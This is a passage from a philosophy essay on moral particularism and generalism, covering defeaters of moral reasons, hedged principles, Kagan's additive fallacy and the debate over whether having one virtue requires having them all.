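If Crisp is right, a judge knows that any cruelty in Joe's game counts against it, whatever else he discovers. But he still has to find out whether the game is cruel, which depends on things like what worms can feel and what exactly Joe enjoys about squashing them. So Crisp's ultimate reasons do not make fewer facts relevant, although a judge who recognises these reasons has a better idea of what to look for.

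### Whether the defeaters are endless

Particularists have often presented holism as their main argument against principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge object that reasons can change with context in a regular way. Their example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a holist view that can be stated in one sentence. Kant arguably thought that promoting someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

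Richard Holton, who shared a symposium with Cullity, makes the same point with a compost heap. Worms like a certain level of acidity, so an alkaline material will improve a heap that is too acidic and harm one that is already alkaline. The amount matters too. The worms need feeding, but too much at once may set off a kind of decomposition that "fries" them. Whether adding the material is good depends on the state of the heap, but a few principles about acidity, volume and worms are enough to account for this. As Holton says, an argument for particularism needs the further claim that there are infinitely many relevant considerations.

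Dancy answers that if holism is true, any moral principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being a pleasure without malice, then pleasure is good in some contexts and not in others, and the principle behind this variation is no accident. They also argue that nobody could reliably judge new cases well unless a finite number of reasons, enablers and defeaters operated in regular ways. Some critics respond that people learn a great deal in other areas without principles, and that even a wise person may fail when a situation is utterly new.

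Holism leaves the number of defeaters open. The best evidence that they are endless is what Holton calls the supersession argument. Given an act described in non-moral terms and a principle on which it is good, one can always think of a further feature that would make it bad, and can do so again if the principle is amended. Berker's remark that only three or four enablers come to mind seems to point the other way, but both may be correct, because there can be endlessly many particular defeaters and only a few kinds. Someone can force a promise out of another person with a gun, a knife, a compromising letter or countless other means, but all of them disable the promise by being duress. A woman who remembers offering to help her friend over a pleasant lunch can rule them all out at once, as someone can see that there is no elephant in the kitchen without knowing what is in the drawers. So even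 if the possible defeaters are endless, it does not follow that a judge must know the whole situation to rule them out.

### The Grabit brothers

Schroeder (2008), in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting*, tries to explain why reasons seem to come and go without supposing that they really do. He uses an old example from epistemology in which a witness sees Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt, cackle and scurry off. This gives her a good reason to believe that Tom stole a book. She then learns that Tom has an identical twin, Tim, and many philosophers judge that what she saw is now no reason at all to believe that Tom did it. Schroeder adds a third identical brother, Tam. If the witness still concludes that Tom is the thief, her conclusion is even less reasonable than it would be with only two brothers, so what she saw must still have carried some weight when there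 were two.

Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose the town has 10,000 people, each equally likely beforehand to commit the theft. Seeing a thief with Tom's face raises the probability that Tom is the thief from 1/10,000 to 1 if he has no double, 1/2 if he has one, and 1/3 if he has two. The witness would lack evidence against Tom in particular only if everyone in town had his face.

Schroeder thinks we overlook such weak reasons because we seldom need them. If God listed everything to be said for and against an act, the list might be infinite, and people with limited time would care only about the top of it. So when someone calls a fact a reason, we take her to mean a fairly weighty one, and a reason that has lost most of its weight seems to have disappeared. This explanation works better for reasons that disappear than for reasons that switch from favouring an act to counting against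 it. Attenuation can reduce the weight of Joe's pleasure to nothing, but explaining how the pleasure could count against squashing the worms presumably requires a separate reason against it, such as the malice involved.

For Schroeder, however, a reason has its full weight only if nothing anywhere attenuates it. This is a general fact, like the fact that all swans are white, and however much of the world we describe, there may be a black swan somewhere else. Attenuators can also have attenuators. The witness's evidence regains its force if the twins' mother says that Tim is in Thailand, and loses it again if she is a notorious liar. Schroeder thinks that these chains eventually run out, so a reason has a definite weight. His account therefore supports a dependence claim, on which the weight of one reason depends on everything that might attenuate it. It does not support the knowledge requirement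 unless one must examine every instance to be justified in believing a general claim, and people can reasonably believe that Tom has no twin without checking the birth records.

### Principles with exceptions built in

Holton and Väyrynen both think that principles can survive exceptions, and their proposals suggest different accounts of what a judge has to know. Holton starts from a problem about logic. If a conclusion follows deductively from some premises, it still follows when we add another premise. But "this is a killing, so you should not do it" seems to fail once we add that the killing is in self-defence. Holton's solution is to give every principle an extra clause:

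1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing, and that's it, you should not do it.
3. That's it.
4. So you should not do this.

"That's it" means that no other true principle and set of true facts supersedes the ones in the argument. One argument supersedes another if its description of the act includes the other's and adds to it, and its verdict is incompatible with the other's. "This is a killing in self-defence, so you may do it" would supersede the argument above. If the killing is in self-defence, line 3 is false. If it is not, the fact that it might have been does not undermine the argument; as Holton puts it, "Why be worried by hypotheticals?"

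Holton can then hold that each true verdict follows from the facts and some finite set of true principles, while denying that any one finite set yields all the true verdicts. He compares this with Gödel's result that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic. Mathematicians still prove particular theorems despite that result. So a judge can justify a verdict without having a complete moral code, which on this view could not be finite.

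Holton's own comparison suggests that one can know line 3, that nothing else is relevant, without knowing everything else. Suppose that at parties one ought to seek out the most influential guest. A list of guests and their influence is not enough, because one also has to know that the list is complete. The host could vouch for that, even to someone who has met none of the guests. Holton notes that a utilitarian needs a similar premise, that these are all the pleasures and pains, and that even someone who had listed every non-moral fact would need the premise that these were all the facts. He accepts that nobody can be certain of such a premise, much as Ross accepted that nobody can be certain of their particular duties.

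Väyrynen objects that clauses like Holton's do not explain why some conditions are exceptions and others are not. On his account, whenever a fact is a moral reason, something explains why, and he calls this the basis of the reason. Philosophers disagree about the basis of the reason to keep promises. It may be that keeping them sustains a practice that benefits everyone, or that it respects the expectations the promiser has created. Väyrynen's principle refers to the basis without specifying it. Roughly, having promised to do something makes doing it right, as far as that goes, provided that doing it stands in whatever relation makes promises matter.

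Whatever explains a moral rule also explains its exceptions. In Väyrynen's example, Mark subtly manipulates Hannah into promising that she will never badmouth him, however he treats her. If this promise gave Hannah a reason to keep quiet, people like Mark could exploit the practice of promising to create reasons for their victims, which would tend to undermine the practice. Hannah also doesn't owe Mark silence on the grounds that he expects it, since he created that expectation by manipulating her. So her promise may give her no reason at all, whether promises give reasons because of the practice of promising or because of the expectations they create. A later paper, Vayrynen (2009), *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, adds that people can grasp such a principle without grasping any particular list of its exceptions.

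This seems to me the most helpful generalist reply to the problem of endless defeaters, because someone who knows what promises are for can recognise a disabler she has never met.

But the principle does not specify the basis, so only someone with some understanding of why promises bind could use it to advise Hannah. That understanding need not be a finished theory, since the two rival theories agree about her case. They may disagree about harder cases, such as when someone can keep one promise only by allowing ten others to be broken.

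### Defaults

The remaining premise is that a justified judge must have ruled out every possible defeater. Dancy's idea of a default reason may help to resist it. He thinks that some facts have a moral status by default. Pain, for example, is bad by default, so its badness needs no further explanation, but any case where it is not bad does. Cullity has a similar notion of a presumptive reason, which is a reason unless something undermines it, and he thinks that a good person will recognise promises and enjoyment as presumptive reasons. On either view, perhaps a judge may take such facts at face value until something suggests otherwise.

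This does not quite follow, because Dancy's asymmetry is about explanation, not evidence. If a phone doesn't play its default ringtone, there must be an explanation, such as the owner having changed the settings. But if most owners change their settings, it would be foolish to bet that a stranger's phone will play the default. As with the lenders who might have gone mad, whether we can safely assume the default depends largely on how common the disablers are. They are probably rare for promises between friends, but not for promises made to a kidnapper.

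A more plausible premise is that a judge must have considered the defeaters that are common in cases of this kind, and any others of which there is some sign. From this it follows only that the woman with the boxes should know a fair amount about promises and something about the circumstances of her own. (How she picks out the defeaters worth considering without going through all the others is a separate problem.)

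### The flattening objection

That reply assumes that some facts matter more often than others, and that some defeaters are common and others rare. Critics of particularism doubt that a particularist is entitled to assume this. If any fact can count for an act, against it or not at all, then pain and the colour of someone's shirt seem to have the same standing, since each matters in some cases and not in others. No fact would then be more central to morality than any other. The critics add that nobody can be skilled at moral judgement if morality has no such structure.

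In his doctoral thesis, *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*, Tuck (2025) agrees with the critics that the existing particularist answers fail, including the appeal to default reasons. In his view, they all fail because nobody can have complete knowledge of moral reality, and so nobody can know its global shape. But he thinks this does not matter, because people only have to decide about the situations they are actually in. For that they need only local structure, meaning which of the reasons present are stronger and which are weaker. People know the weights of reasons by comparing them. Tuck grants that people judge partly by comparing a case with earlier ones, but he points out that this cannot explain how they judge before they have earlier cases to draw on, or how they judge a situation unlike any they have met.

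Tuck's answer is a convincing reply to the demand for a complete map, but it is less clear that someone can compare weights without any general knowledge. He might have in mind something like an ordinary balance. Someone can put two stones in the pans and see which is heavier without knowing what either weighs or anything about other stones. Perhaps the borrower can see in the same way that a likely killing outweighs his friend's claim to the sword, without a general ranking of dangers and property rights.

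But a sensible person trusts a balance because she has seen it work on other stones, and she would have little reason to trust one that nobody had tested. The borrower, too, might want assurance that fear or greed has not distorted his sense of how much the danger matters, and he could hardly get it from this one comparison. An externalist will answer that his sense of weight only has to be reliable, whether or not he knows that it is. Even so, it would be surprising if he were reliable about this danger and hopeless about all others.

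A reason's weight also depends on intensifiers and attenuators, which strengthen or weaken it, and a judge has to respond to these correctly. Someone who sees that a stranger's need is less pressing because a doctor is on the way seems to know something about need and doctors that she could apply in other cases. Dancy would accept this. He thinks that an experienced judge knows various ways a feature can matter, just as a competent speaker knows the different uses of "and" in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". This knowledge is general, but it is not knowledge of a principle.

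Particularists usually deny that any finite rule determines how the reasons in a case combine to produce a verdict. Berker argues that if they are right about both this and holism, they can no longer explain what it means for a fact to count in favour of an act. Explaining it as winning comparisons like the borrower's would leave open what happens when a third reason is added to the two compared, because reasons may interact.

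Tuck moves rather quickly from the claim that nobody has complete knowledge of morality to the claim that nobody needs general knowledge of it. General knowledge can be incomplete and still necessary. A walker in unfamiliar hills may have no map, but she knows that streams run downhill and that bright green ground is often bog, and she would be in some trouble if she knew only the slope under her feet.

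## Moral factors that interact, and what one case shows about another

Some moral factors may interact, meaning that the moral effect of one depends on which others are present. The borrower who weighs his friend's claim against the danger may instead expect every moral consideration to count for or against an act with a fixed weight. *A Dilemma for Reasons Additivity* observes that this additive picture accounts for our sense that competing considerations pull in different directions. It would also make moral knowledge easy to extend, because anyone who learned a factor's weight in one case would know its weight in all of them.

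### Moore's organic unities

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes "organic". His example is the consciousness of a beautiful object. The object has little value, or perhaps none, if nobody is ever conscious of it. Consciousness does not seem to be worth much by itself either, since being conscious of dull things often does us no good. Yet Moore thinks that being conscious of something beautiful has great value. If the object and the consciousness are each worth 1, the two together might be worth 20.

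Moore insists that the parts do not become more valuable when they enter such a whole. He compares thinking otherwise to concluding that each of two stones must be two because their number is two. He also attacks a doctrine, which he blages on Hegel's influence, that nothing is true of a part by itself, so anyone who wants to know about the part must study the whole instead. Moore replies that even the statement "this is a part of that whole" means nothing unless we can think of the part separately. On his view, someone can know exactly what a thing is worth without knowing which wholes it will enter, but cannot work out the value of those wholes by adding up the values of their parts.

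Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, prefers to say that the parts themselves change value with context, much as he thinks reasons do. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, compares this view with Moore's using a man who enjoys believing that somebody admires him. For Moore, the enjoyment might be worth +5 whether or not the belief is true. The other person's attitude might be worth +5 if it is admiration, 0 if indifference and −5 if loathing. But the combinations could be worth +20, +3 and −10 respectively, none of which is the sum of its parts. Dancy can say instead that the enjoyment itself is worth +5 when the admiration is real and −5 when the other person loathes him.

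Each account has awkward features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* points out that if someone takes pleasure in another person's pain, Dancy has to explain why this makes the pleasure bad rather than the pain worse. Moore can locate the badness in the combination. Campbell Brown's *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* also argues that Moore's account is more economical because it gives each thing only one value. Fletcher replies that Moore then has to evaluate enjoyment with admiration, enjoyment with indifference and enjoyment with loathing as three separate objects, so he needs as many evaluations as Dancy does. As with the forced promise, a judge has to find out much the same thing on either account, in this case what the other person really thinks.

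### The additive fallacy

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, accused philosophers of ignoring such interactions when they argue from examples. His best-known target is a pair of cases that James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones intends to do the same to his own cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels thought Smith's behaviour was no worse than Jones's. He had designed the cases to differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, so he concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, even when a doctor does it.

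According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan traces this inference to the assumption that an act's moral status is the "net balance or sum" of the separate effects of its factors. Let *b* be the combined effect of everything the two cases have in common, and *d* the effect of killing rather than letting die. If effects add, Smith's act scores *b* + *d* and Jones's scores *b*, so the difference is *d* whatever *b* is. A value of *d* found in the bathroom case would then also hold in a hospital case. If effects do not add, the difference may depend on *b*, so finding no difference in the bathroom case does not settle whether there is one in the hospital case.

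Kagan objects that the same method can yield contradictory results. Woollard illustrates this in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* with a mountain rescue worker driving two injured people to hospital. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside, and both passengers will die if the driver stops to free him. In the other, the boulder is blocking the road, and the driver can get through only by pushing it onto Charlie. It seems clear that the driver may leave Charlie to die in the first version but may not push the boulder in the second. By Rachels's reasoning, *d* is therefore zero in the bathroom case but not in the mountain case.

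The effects of moral factors might still add if the bathroom cases are flawed. Richard Trammell says that if we can't taste the difference between two wines mixed with green persimmon juice, it doesn't follow that the wines are the same. The greed of Smith and Jones may similarly hide a real difference between what they do. Scott Hill objects that the cases differ in another way, because only Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die.

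Warren Quinn explains how both pairs of judgements can be correct. He thinks that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but that an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die may be equally bad. Similarly, the police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter someone's home, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Saving two lives is enough to justify the driver in leaving Charlie, but not in crushing him. Smith and Jones have no justification. So the moral difference between killing and letting die depends on what else can be said for the act, which is the sort of interaction Kagan had in mind.

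Kagan also asks why moral factors should add rather than, say, multiply. Suppose that a death counts as −10, that causing it rather than allowing it doubles the score, and that the victim's being a murderous attacker multiplies it by zero. Killing an innocent person then scores −20 and letting one die −10, but killing the attacker and letting him die both score 0. Causing the death doubles the score every time, yet it makes a difference of 10 in one pair and none in the other. The numbers are crude, but the judgement about attackers is not eccentric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) reports a broad consensus, strict pacifists aside, that a victim may kill a culpable attacker when nothing else will save his life. (Someone who believes in addition can reply that killing the attacker is still worse than letting him die, and that both are good enough to be permissible.)

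### Cutting and consent

Surgery is a harder case for addition. The two factors are cutting into a person's body and that person's consent. A case with neither factor scores 0. Consent alone also scores 0, since signing a consent form changes little if no surgery follows. Cutting without consent scores −8. If the effects add, cutting contributes −8 and consent contributes nothing, so cutting with consent should also score −8. But most people think consensual surgery is permissible. If we give it a score of 0, we need an extra +8 that appears only when cutting and consent occur together.

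The value of a cure can't explain why surgery is permissible with consent but not without it, because a cure can be added to both cases. If it is worth +10, consensual surgery rises from −8 to +2, and so does surgery on a competent adult who has refused it. Whatever the cure is worth, addition gives the two operations the same score, so no cut-off can permit one and forbid the other. Giving consent a value of +8 would separate them, but it would also make signing a consent form a very good act even if the patient then went home without surgery.

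Redescribing the factors is more promising. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a similar case inspired by Kant, in which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. In one of his illustrations, the outcome is worth 6 if a virtuous person is happy and 4 if they are unhappy, but 2 if a vicious person is unhappy and 0 if they are happy. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the relevant factor in such cases is whether people get what they deserve. Brown's numbers then add up, with 4 for virtue and 2 for getting what one deserves. The surgery scores also add up if we replace "cutting" with "cutting without consent". However, we still have to ask about virtue and consent, so the interaction has only moved from the sum into the definition of a factor.

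Brown shows that, whatever scores we give to the complete cases, we can always redescribe them using parts whose values add up to those scores. His parts are statements that each rule out exactly one complete case, so the surgery example, which has four complete cases, has four such statements. Let the statement that there is no cutting without consent be worth 16/3, and let each of the others be worth −8/3. Consensual surgery makes every statement true except the one that rules it out, so its value is 16/3 − 8/3 − 8/3 = 0. Cutting without consent makes only the three statements worth −8/3 true, so its value is −8.

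So addition, as Brown defines it, is compatible with any pattern of moral judgements about complete cases, and he suggests calling Kagan's fallacy the "Naive Additive Fallacy". But these parts don't help us predict the score for consensual surgery, because we need that score to work out what the parts are worth. Brown does not claim that the parts explain the value of the whole, and he thinks it very implausible that they could.

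### How much there is to learn

If the effects of two yes-or-no moral factors add, three numbers are enough to describe every case: a baseline and an effect for each factor. If the factors can interact, a fourth number is needed, and it cannot be derived from the other three. For *n* such factors, addition requires *n* + 1 numbers, whereas factors that interact freely may require a separate number for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. For ten factors, that is 11 numbers against 1,024. A person, or a model trained on cases, could then know the right verdict on 1,023 combinations and have no basis for predicting the last.

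A patient who wonders whether her own operation is permissible needs only one of the 1,024 scores, and if she can judge her case directly, she doesn't need the others to find it. This argument for the knowledge requirement is therefore weaker than it looks. The difficulty arises for someone who tries to infer the score of a new case from the scores of others.

Even then, 1,024 is the worst case. Many interactions may involve only two or three factors, as cutting and consent do. The table lists the number of scores and effects to learn under different assumptions.

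| Factors | Effects add | Pairs may interact | Pairs and triples may interact | Any factors may interact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 26 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 176 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,351 | 1,048,576 |

Moral interactions may involve more factors than this. Consent to surgery seems to count only if the patient is competent, knows what the operation involves and is not acting under threat, so at least five factors interact. But some factors may be irrelevant to most cases. If only four of the ten matter to surgery, there are 16 combinations to learn instead of 1,024, though someone still has to know which four matter.

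A principle can also state how factors interact, as with Holton's compost heap, so a large number of combinations is a problem only if their scores follow no pattern. The five factors in surgery have 32 combinations, but one sentence covers them: cutting someone scores −8 unless that person gives competent, informed and unforced consent, and every other combination scores 0. When ten factors multiply, each can affect the influence of the others, but a person still needs only 11 numbers, a baseline and ten multipliers.

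### Arguing from a pair of cases

A single case can still refute a claim that allows no exceptions. One permissible operation shows that cutting people open is not always wrong. A pair of cases can show whether a factor matters against a particular background. If Rachels is right about Smith and Jones, killing is not always worse than letting die. But he cannot infer directly from this that killing is no worse when a doctor's patient is in pain and has asked to die, because the request and the doctor's motive may both change how much killing matters morally.

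Someone who suspects an interaction can test for it with four cases instead of two. In these cases, the doctor either kills the patient or lets the patient die, and the patient either has or has not asked for death. If killing seems worse than letting die only when the patient has made no request, the request affects how much that difference matters. This tests only one interaction, and there may be others. It also assumes that we can detect fairly small differences between unpleasant cases, which Trammell's example of the wine drinker may give us reason to doubt.

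A pair of cases is more informative when we have some idea why the factor matters. If consent matters to surgery because people have a special say over their own bodies, it should matter to tattoos too, and the surgeon's consent should not replace the patient's. Neither prediction follows from the score of −8. Woollard thinks the mountain cases show at most that people treat doing and allowing harm differently, and looks for a justification in the idea that our bodies belong to us. On this proposal, we need protection both from what others would do to our bodies and from having to let others use them. That would explain why the driver may not push the boulder onto Charlie. The proposal does not make it impermissible to kill a patient who asks to die, and Woollard does not think it does.

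## Whether having one virtue requires having them all

If moral considerations interact, someone who responds to only one type may respond badly even to that type. Kindness involves attending to other people's feelings and fairness involves attending to their rights, but how to respond to one person's feelings can depend on another person's rights. So it is not obvious that anyone could be kind without also being fair. Aristotle thought that whoever fully has one virtue has them all, which philosophers call the reciprocity of the virtues. If he was right, and if sound judgement requires virtue, then judging even a small act of kindness may require grasping everything that matters morally.

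The thesis has many versions. *What's up with the unity of the virtues?* (2021) quotes a footnote in which Hursthouse recalls that Sophie-Grace Chappell once distinguished about thirty. In *What Knowledge is Necessary for Virtue?*, Bailey (2010) separates Aristotle's version from one associated with Socrates, which holds that all the virtues are the same thing, knowledge of the good.

Aristotle's argument relies on practical wisdom, the ability to see what is good to do and to deliberate well about how to do it. Badhwar, in *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, divides the argument into three steps: each virtue requires practical wisdom, practical wisdom is a single thing, and anyone who has it has all the virtues. The second step is open to doubt, because Aristotelians often give practical wisdom as many as seven functions, and a different trait might perform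 each one. Hacker-Wright (2024), in *The Practical Unity of Practical Wisdom*, replies that it is one trait because it has one overall function, enabling us to pursue the good as good. But something with a single function can still work better in some conditions than in others, just as many people's eyes see well up close but badly at a distance.

### McDowell's argument

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He starts from what it is to be kind. A kind person behaves kindly when the situation calls for it, and does so because he sees that it does, not from blind instinct like a lioness defending her cubs. McDowell calls this a reliable sensitivity and compares it to perception. The person need not have the concept of kindness, as long as he can see that this is the thing to do. The argument then runs as follows:

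1. A virtue produces nothing but right conduct.
2. Where someone's feelings are at stake, the right thing to do sometimes depends on a consideration of fairness.
3. So a fully kind person must notice such considerations and be able to tell when to act on them.
4. There is no limit to which virtues' concerns can arise together in one situation.
5. So a fully kind person must be sensitive to the concerns of every virtue.

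McDowell discusses kindness through a schematic case in which a proposed action will upset one person, but the morally important fact is that someone else has a right. To fill it in, suppose that Ada has kept a friend's piano in her living room for years. The friend dies and leaves the piano to Ben, who asks for it. The executor knows that losing it will upset Ada. If he had only a tendency to be gentle with people's feelings, he would let her keep it, and so wrong Ben. Since a virtue produces nothing but right conduct, this tendency cannot be the virtue of kindness. A kind executor has the piano moved and shows his kindness in how he tells Ada. The same reasoning applies to courage, honesty and the other virtues.

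Other pairs of virtues also depend on each other. Julia Annas, a scholar of ancient ethics, points out that a compassionate person may need courage to defend someone against a bully. If the person lacks courage, the victim cannot rely on their compassion.

McDowell claims only that a virtuous person should be able to find the right answer where one exists. He does not assume that every situation has a single right answer, or even a satisfactory one. He also thinks that, for a virtuous person, the winning consideration "silences" the others rather than outweighing them. When courage demands that a soldier stay at his post, a brave soldier sees the danger as no reason at all to leave, and one who stays but has to master the urge to run has only self-control. Silencing seems less plausible in Ada's case, because her distress still gives the executor a reason to be gentle with her, but the argument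 for reciprocity does not depend on it.

McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single ability to recognise what situations require, rather than separate sensitivities. Words like "kind" and "fair" pick out similarities among uses of this ability. Unlike Zhu Xi, he does not think that the ability comes from studying a pattern in the world. Nor does he think that anyone could write down what a virtuous person knows, since even a subtle and thoughtful code would eventually give an answer that seemed wrong to whoever wrote it. His argument therefore requires a virtuous person to grasp everything that matters morally, but this grasp is more like perception than like knowledge of a theory.

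### Knowing how much things matter

Wolf (2007), in *Moral Psychology and the Unity of the Virtues*, defends a qualified version of the thesis. Virtue requires knowing what matters, and Wolf thinks this knowledge is holistic, because knowing how important something is means knowing how important it is relative to other things. An executor who knows that Ada's feelings matter, but not whether they matter more or less than Ben's right to the piano, does not really know how much they matter. Having one virtue perfectly therefore requires the knowledge that every other virtue requires.

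Wolf's version applies even when a situation involves only one concern. Even if only Ada had ever wanted the piano, an executor who would ruin a stranger to spare her a moment's sadness would be wrong about how much her sadness matters.

Comparative knowledge, however, can be partial. Ten things that matter make 45 pairs, and someone may compare one pair correctly without being able to compare the other 44. The executor can know that Ben's right comes before Ada's wish to keep the piano without knowing how either compares with loyalty to one's country. Seneca's argument about friendship and money had the same gap. Wolf can accept this, since her conclusion concerns perfect and complete virtue. It is a problem only for someone who infers that the executor cannot judge the case in front of him.

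### Situations that never arise

Suppose an executor has worked for thirty years without handling a contested bequest. He has comforted many bereaved people and never done anything unkind or unfair. McDowell's argument still implies that he is not fully kind if he would have let Ada keep Ben's piano.

Bailey explains why McDowell's argument has to rely on cases that people never meet. A virtue is supposed to be stable across situations, including ones that never arise. Suppose a commander fights bravely in a battle that never calls for generosity. If he would not have known how a need for generosity affected what courage required, then on this view he does not truly have courage, though it would normally be bizarre to say that his courage depended on his generosity. The view holds that an agent's virtue lies in how firmly he grasps its demands, and a person who has never been tested may or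 may not have that grasp. Two executors could have identical records even though only one of them would have given Ben the piano. Without counterfactual cases, McDowell could show only that people need whichever virtues their own lives happen to call on together.

If we count every possible situation, however, the argument implies that having one virtue requires practical knowledge as well as the other virtues. The kind thing to do may be to save someone's life, which may require knowing first aid, how to treat hypothermia or how to amputate a limb with a pocketknife. Terence Irwin complained that Aristotle's standard would apparently require a completely virtuous person to be a doctor or a plumber. Hursthouse and Philippa Foot reply that virtue requires only knowledge that anyone can gain in an ordinary life. Hursthouse includes basic first aid, which is fairly easy to learn and could prove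 critical.

Bailey finds this cut-off unexplained. If virtue means succeeding in doing what is right, any knowledge that makes success more likely should make a person more virtuous. She accepts that being able to perform an emergency tracheotomy makes someone more virtuous, other things being equal, but only slightly, because the skill is rarely needed.

Most people would probably say that the first person is more useful, not more virtuous. If they are right, McDowell's first premise is too strong, because a virtuous person can fail to do the right thing through ignorance of surgery. A defender of reciprocity then has to explain why ignorance of fairness is different. Perhaps an executor who overlooks Ben's right does not care enough about Ben, whereas someone who can't perform a tracheotomy may care a great deal about the person choking. This answer is sensible, but it makes the thesis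 depend on what people care about rather than on how often they succeed.

Aristotle sometimes relaxes the first premise. As Badhwar notes, he says that a generous person occasionally gives too much and regrets it, and that a mild person is sometimes too ready to pardon. On her reading, he even allows that a virtuous man may defraud someone under great temptation without losing his virtue, as long as he does not make a habit of it.

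### How much fairness a kind person needs

Gary Watson accepted McDowell's premises but thought they supported only a weaker conclusion, that a fully kind person must get fairness right in situations where kindness is also relevant. Reciprocity requires such a person to get fairness right in every situation where it is relevant. An executor could be fully kind and still have no idea how to divide a tax bill fairly between two companies when nobody's feelings are at stake.

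McDowell might answer that feelings could be at stake in almost any such case. Suppose the accountant at one of the companies will be heartbroken if the company has to pay more. The executor cannot know whether her feelings should affect the division without knowing what a fair division would be. So nearly every situation in *F* has a similar one that is also in *K*, which a fully kind person would have to judge correctly. It would be strange if he could divide the bill fairly only when the accountant was upset. Watson admits something close to this, and Bailey concludes that his correction, though sound, does not take us far from the original thesis.

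Watson shows that a mistake about fairness does not always count against a person's kindness; whether it does depends on where the mistake occurs. Others have developed this into the view that someone with one virtue needs only to be morally decent where the other virtues are concerned.

Christopher Toner defends the full thesis against such weaker versions. He argues that decency without virtue is unsteady, because someone who does the fair thing while wishing he could do otherwise will sometimes give in. He also adopts Badhwar's observation that people who have self-control but not virtue are less likely than virtuous people to notice that someone is in need. An executor who resents Ben but is determined to be fair may follow the will exactly, yet never think to tell Ben that the piano has a cracked soundboard. Toner does not claim to have proved full unity, and he suggests a modification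 to it. He doubts, for instance, that a person who was merely decent at being witty or agreeable would fall short of the other virtues as a result.

These points show that a defect in one virtue makes the others less reliable. Whether a person with such a defect still has the other virtues depends on how reliable someone must be to have a virtue, and defenders of the thesis disagree about that. Daniel Russell, for example, thinks the virtues are united as ideal models but finds it highly implausible that they are united in actual people.

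### The brave Nazi

Some philosophers reject the first premise, that a virtue cannot produce wrong conduct. A Nazi who faces death calmly for his cause seems brave, and his bravery helps him do wrong. If he has the virtue of courage, the premise is false. Daniel Jacobson accepts that the Nazi has this virtue and says it makes him admirable in a limited sense. Linda Zagzebski compares him to a cellist who has begun to learn the proper technique and at first plays worse than she did with her old method, but is closer to playing really well. Similarly, if someone could turn the Nazi towards a good cause, he would be a better person than a well-meaning coward.

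Bailey replies that a trait which might have contributed to good conduct is not yet a virtue. We can admire the Nazi's steadiness as something that could become courage, while reserving the word "courage" for people who face danger for the right reasons. She admits that there is no decisive argument and that the matter depends on intuition.

The disagreement may be partly about the word "courage", but the case does separate two judgements that a brave person makes. One is how great the danger is and how to act in spite of it. The other is whether the goal is worth the danger. The Nazi may make the first judgement very well and the second very badly. If courage includes only the first ability, he has it without justice, and reciprocity is false. But then his courage does not enable him to judge whether he ought to hold his position, since that depends on what he is defending. A similar case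 is harder to find for kindness, since few people would say that a guard's tenderness towards his fellow guards made him a kind man.

### Separate parts of life

People seem to have some virtues without others. Bailey mentions Gandhi, whom people admire for his fortitude although he seems to have been too controlling of his sons. Hursthouse thinks that we nevertheless expect the virtues to go together. When we learn that a man who ran into a burning building to save a stranger is also a rapist, we are surprised and puzzled, which we would not be if we thought courage and decency were unrelated. *What's up with the unity of the virtues?* objects that a mere correlation between the virtues would also explain our surprise. We would be surprised if someone lost at arm wrestling to a friend who lifts much lighter weights, even though the two feats use different muscles.

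Badhwar (1996) holds that each virtue requires the rest only within what she calls a domain, an area of practical concern such as work or family. Someone with a virtue in one domain may lack that virtue, and any other, in a different domain. But having it implies that he is not vicious in most other domains, nor ignorant of the basic elements of other people's good. Her example in *Moral Character* (2013) is a courageous judge who is an unkind mother. The judge must also be just, and have whatever other virtues a judge needs, but she may lack them at home.

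This restriction fits Badhwar's view of practical wisdom. She thinks that being wise about everything would require a deeper understanding of oneself, other people and institutions than anyone could acquire in one lifetime. Even the rare people who are virtuous throughout their everyday lives will hold some false theories about law or economics, and may act on them when they vote or sit on juries. She also finds some support in Aristotle, who remarks that some men are cowards in war but face the loss of money with confidence.

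One worry is that domains will keep shrinking. The philosopher John Doris argues that people have only very narrow traits, such as bravery when sailing with friends in rough weather. Badhwar replies that traits this narrow are not virtues, because a virtue involves understanding, which has to be fairly general, just as understanding a language requires understanding more than one sentence of it.

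A more serious difficulty is that a single situation can involve more than one domain. If the judge learns during a trial that her daughter is ill, she has to compare the claims of the defendant with those of her child, and skill in only one domain may not be enough. Badhwar acknowledges that domains are porous. In Bailey's example, someone who has to divide goods or blame between friends and strangers cannot treat his friends justly without knowing what the strangers deserve. McDowell's fourth premise applies here too, because concerns from different domains can arise in the same situation, just as concerns of different virtues can. Badhwar's boundaries therefore do not hold if virtue requires success in every possible situation, though they may hold if it requires only good reliability in the situations that usually arise.

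Bailey also doubts that the virtues within a domain develop together. Someone who has just begun learning to be kind to his friends may find it harder to tell them unwelcome truths than a less kind person would. He has not yet grasped that kindness sometimes requires honesty, so his progress in kindness temporarily hinders his progress in honesty.

### Near and distant virtues

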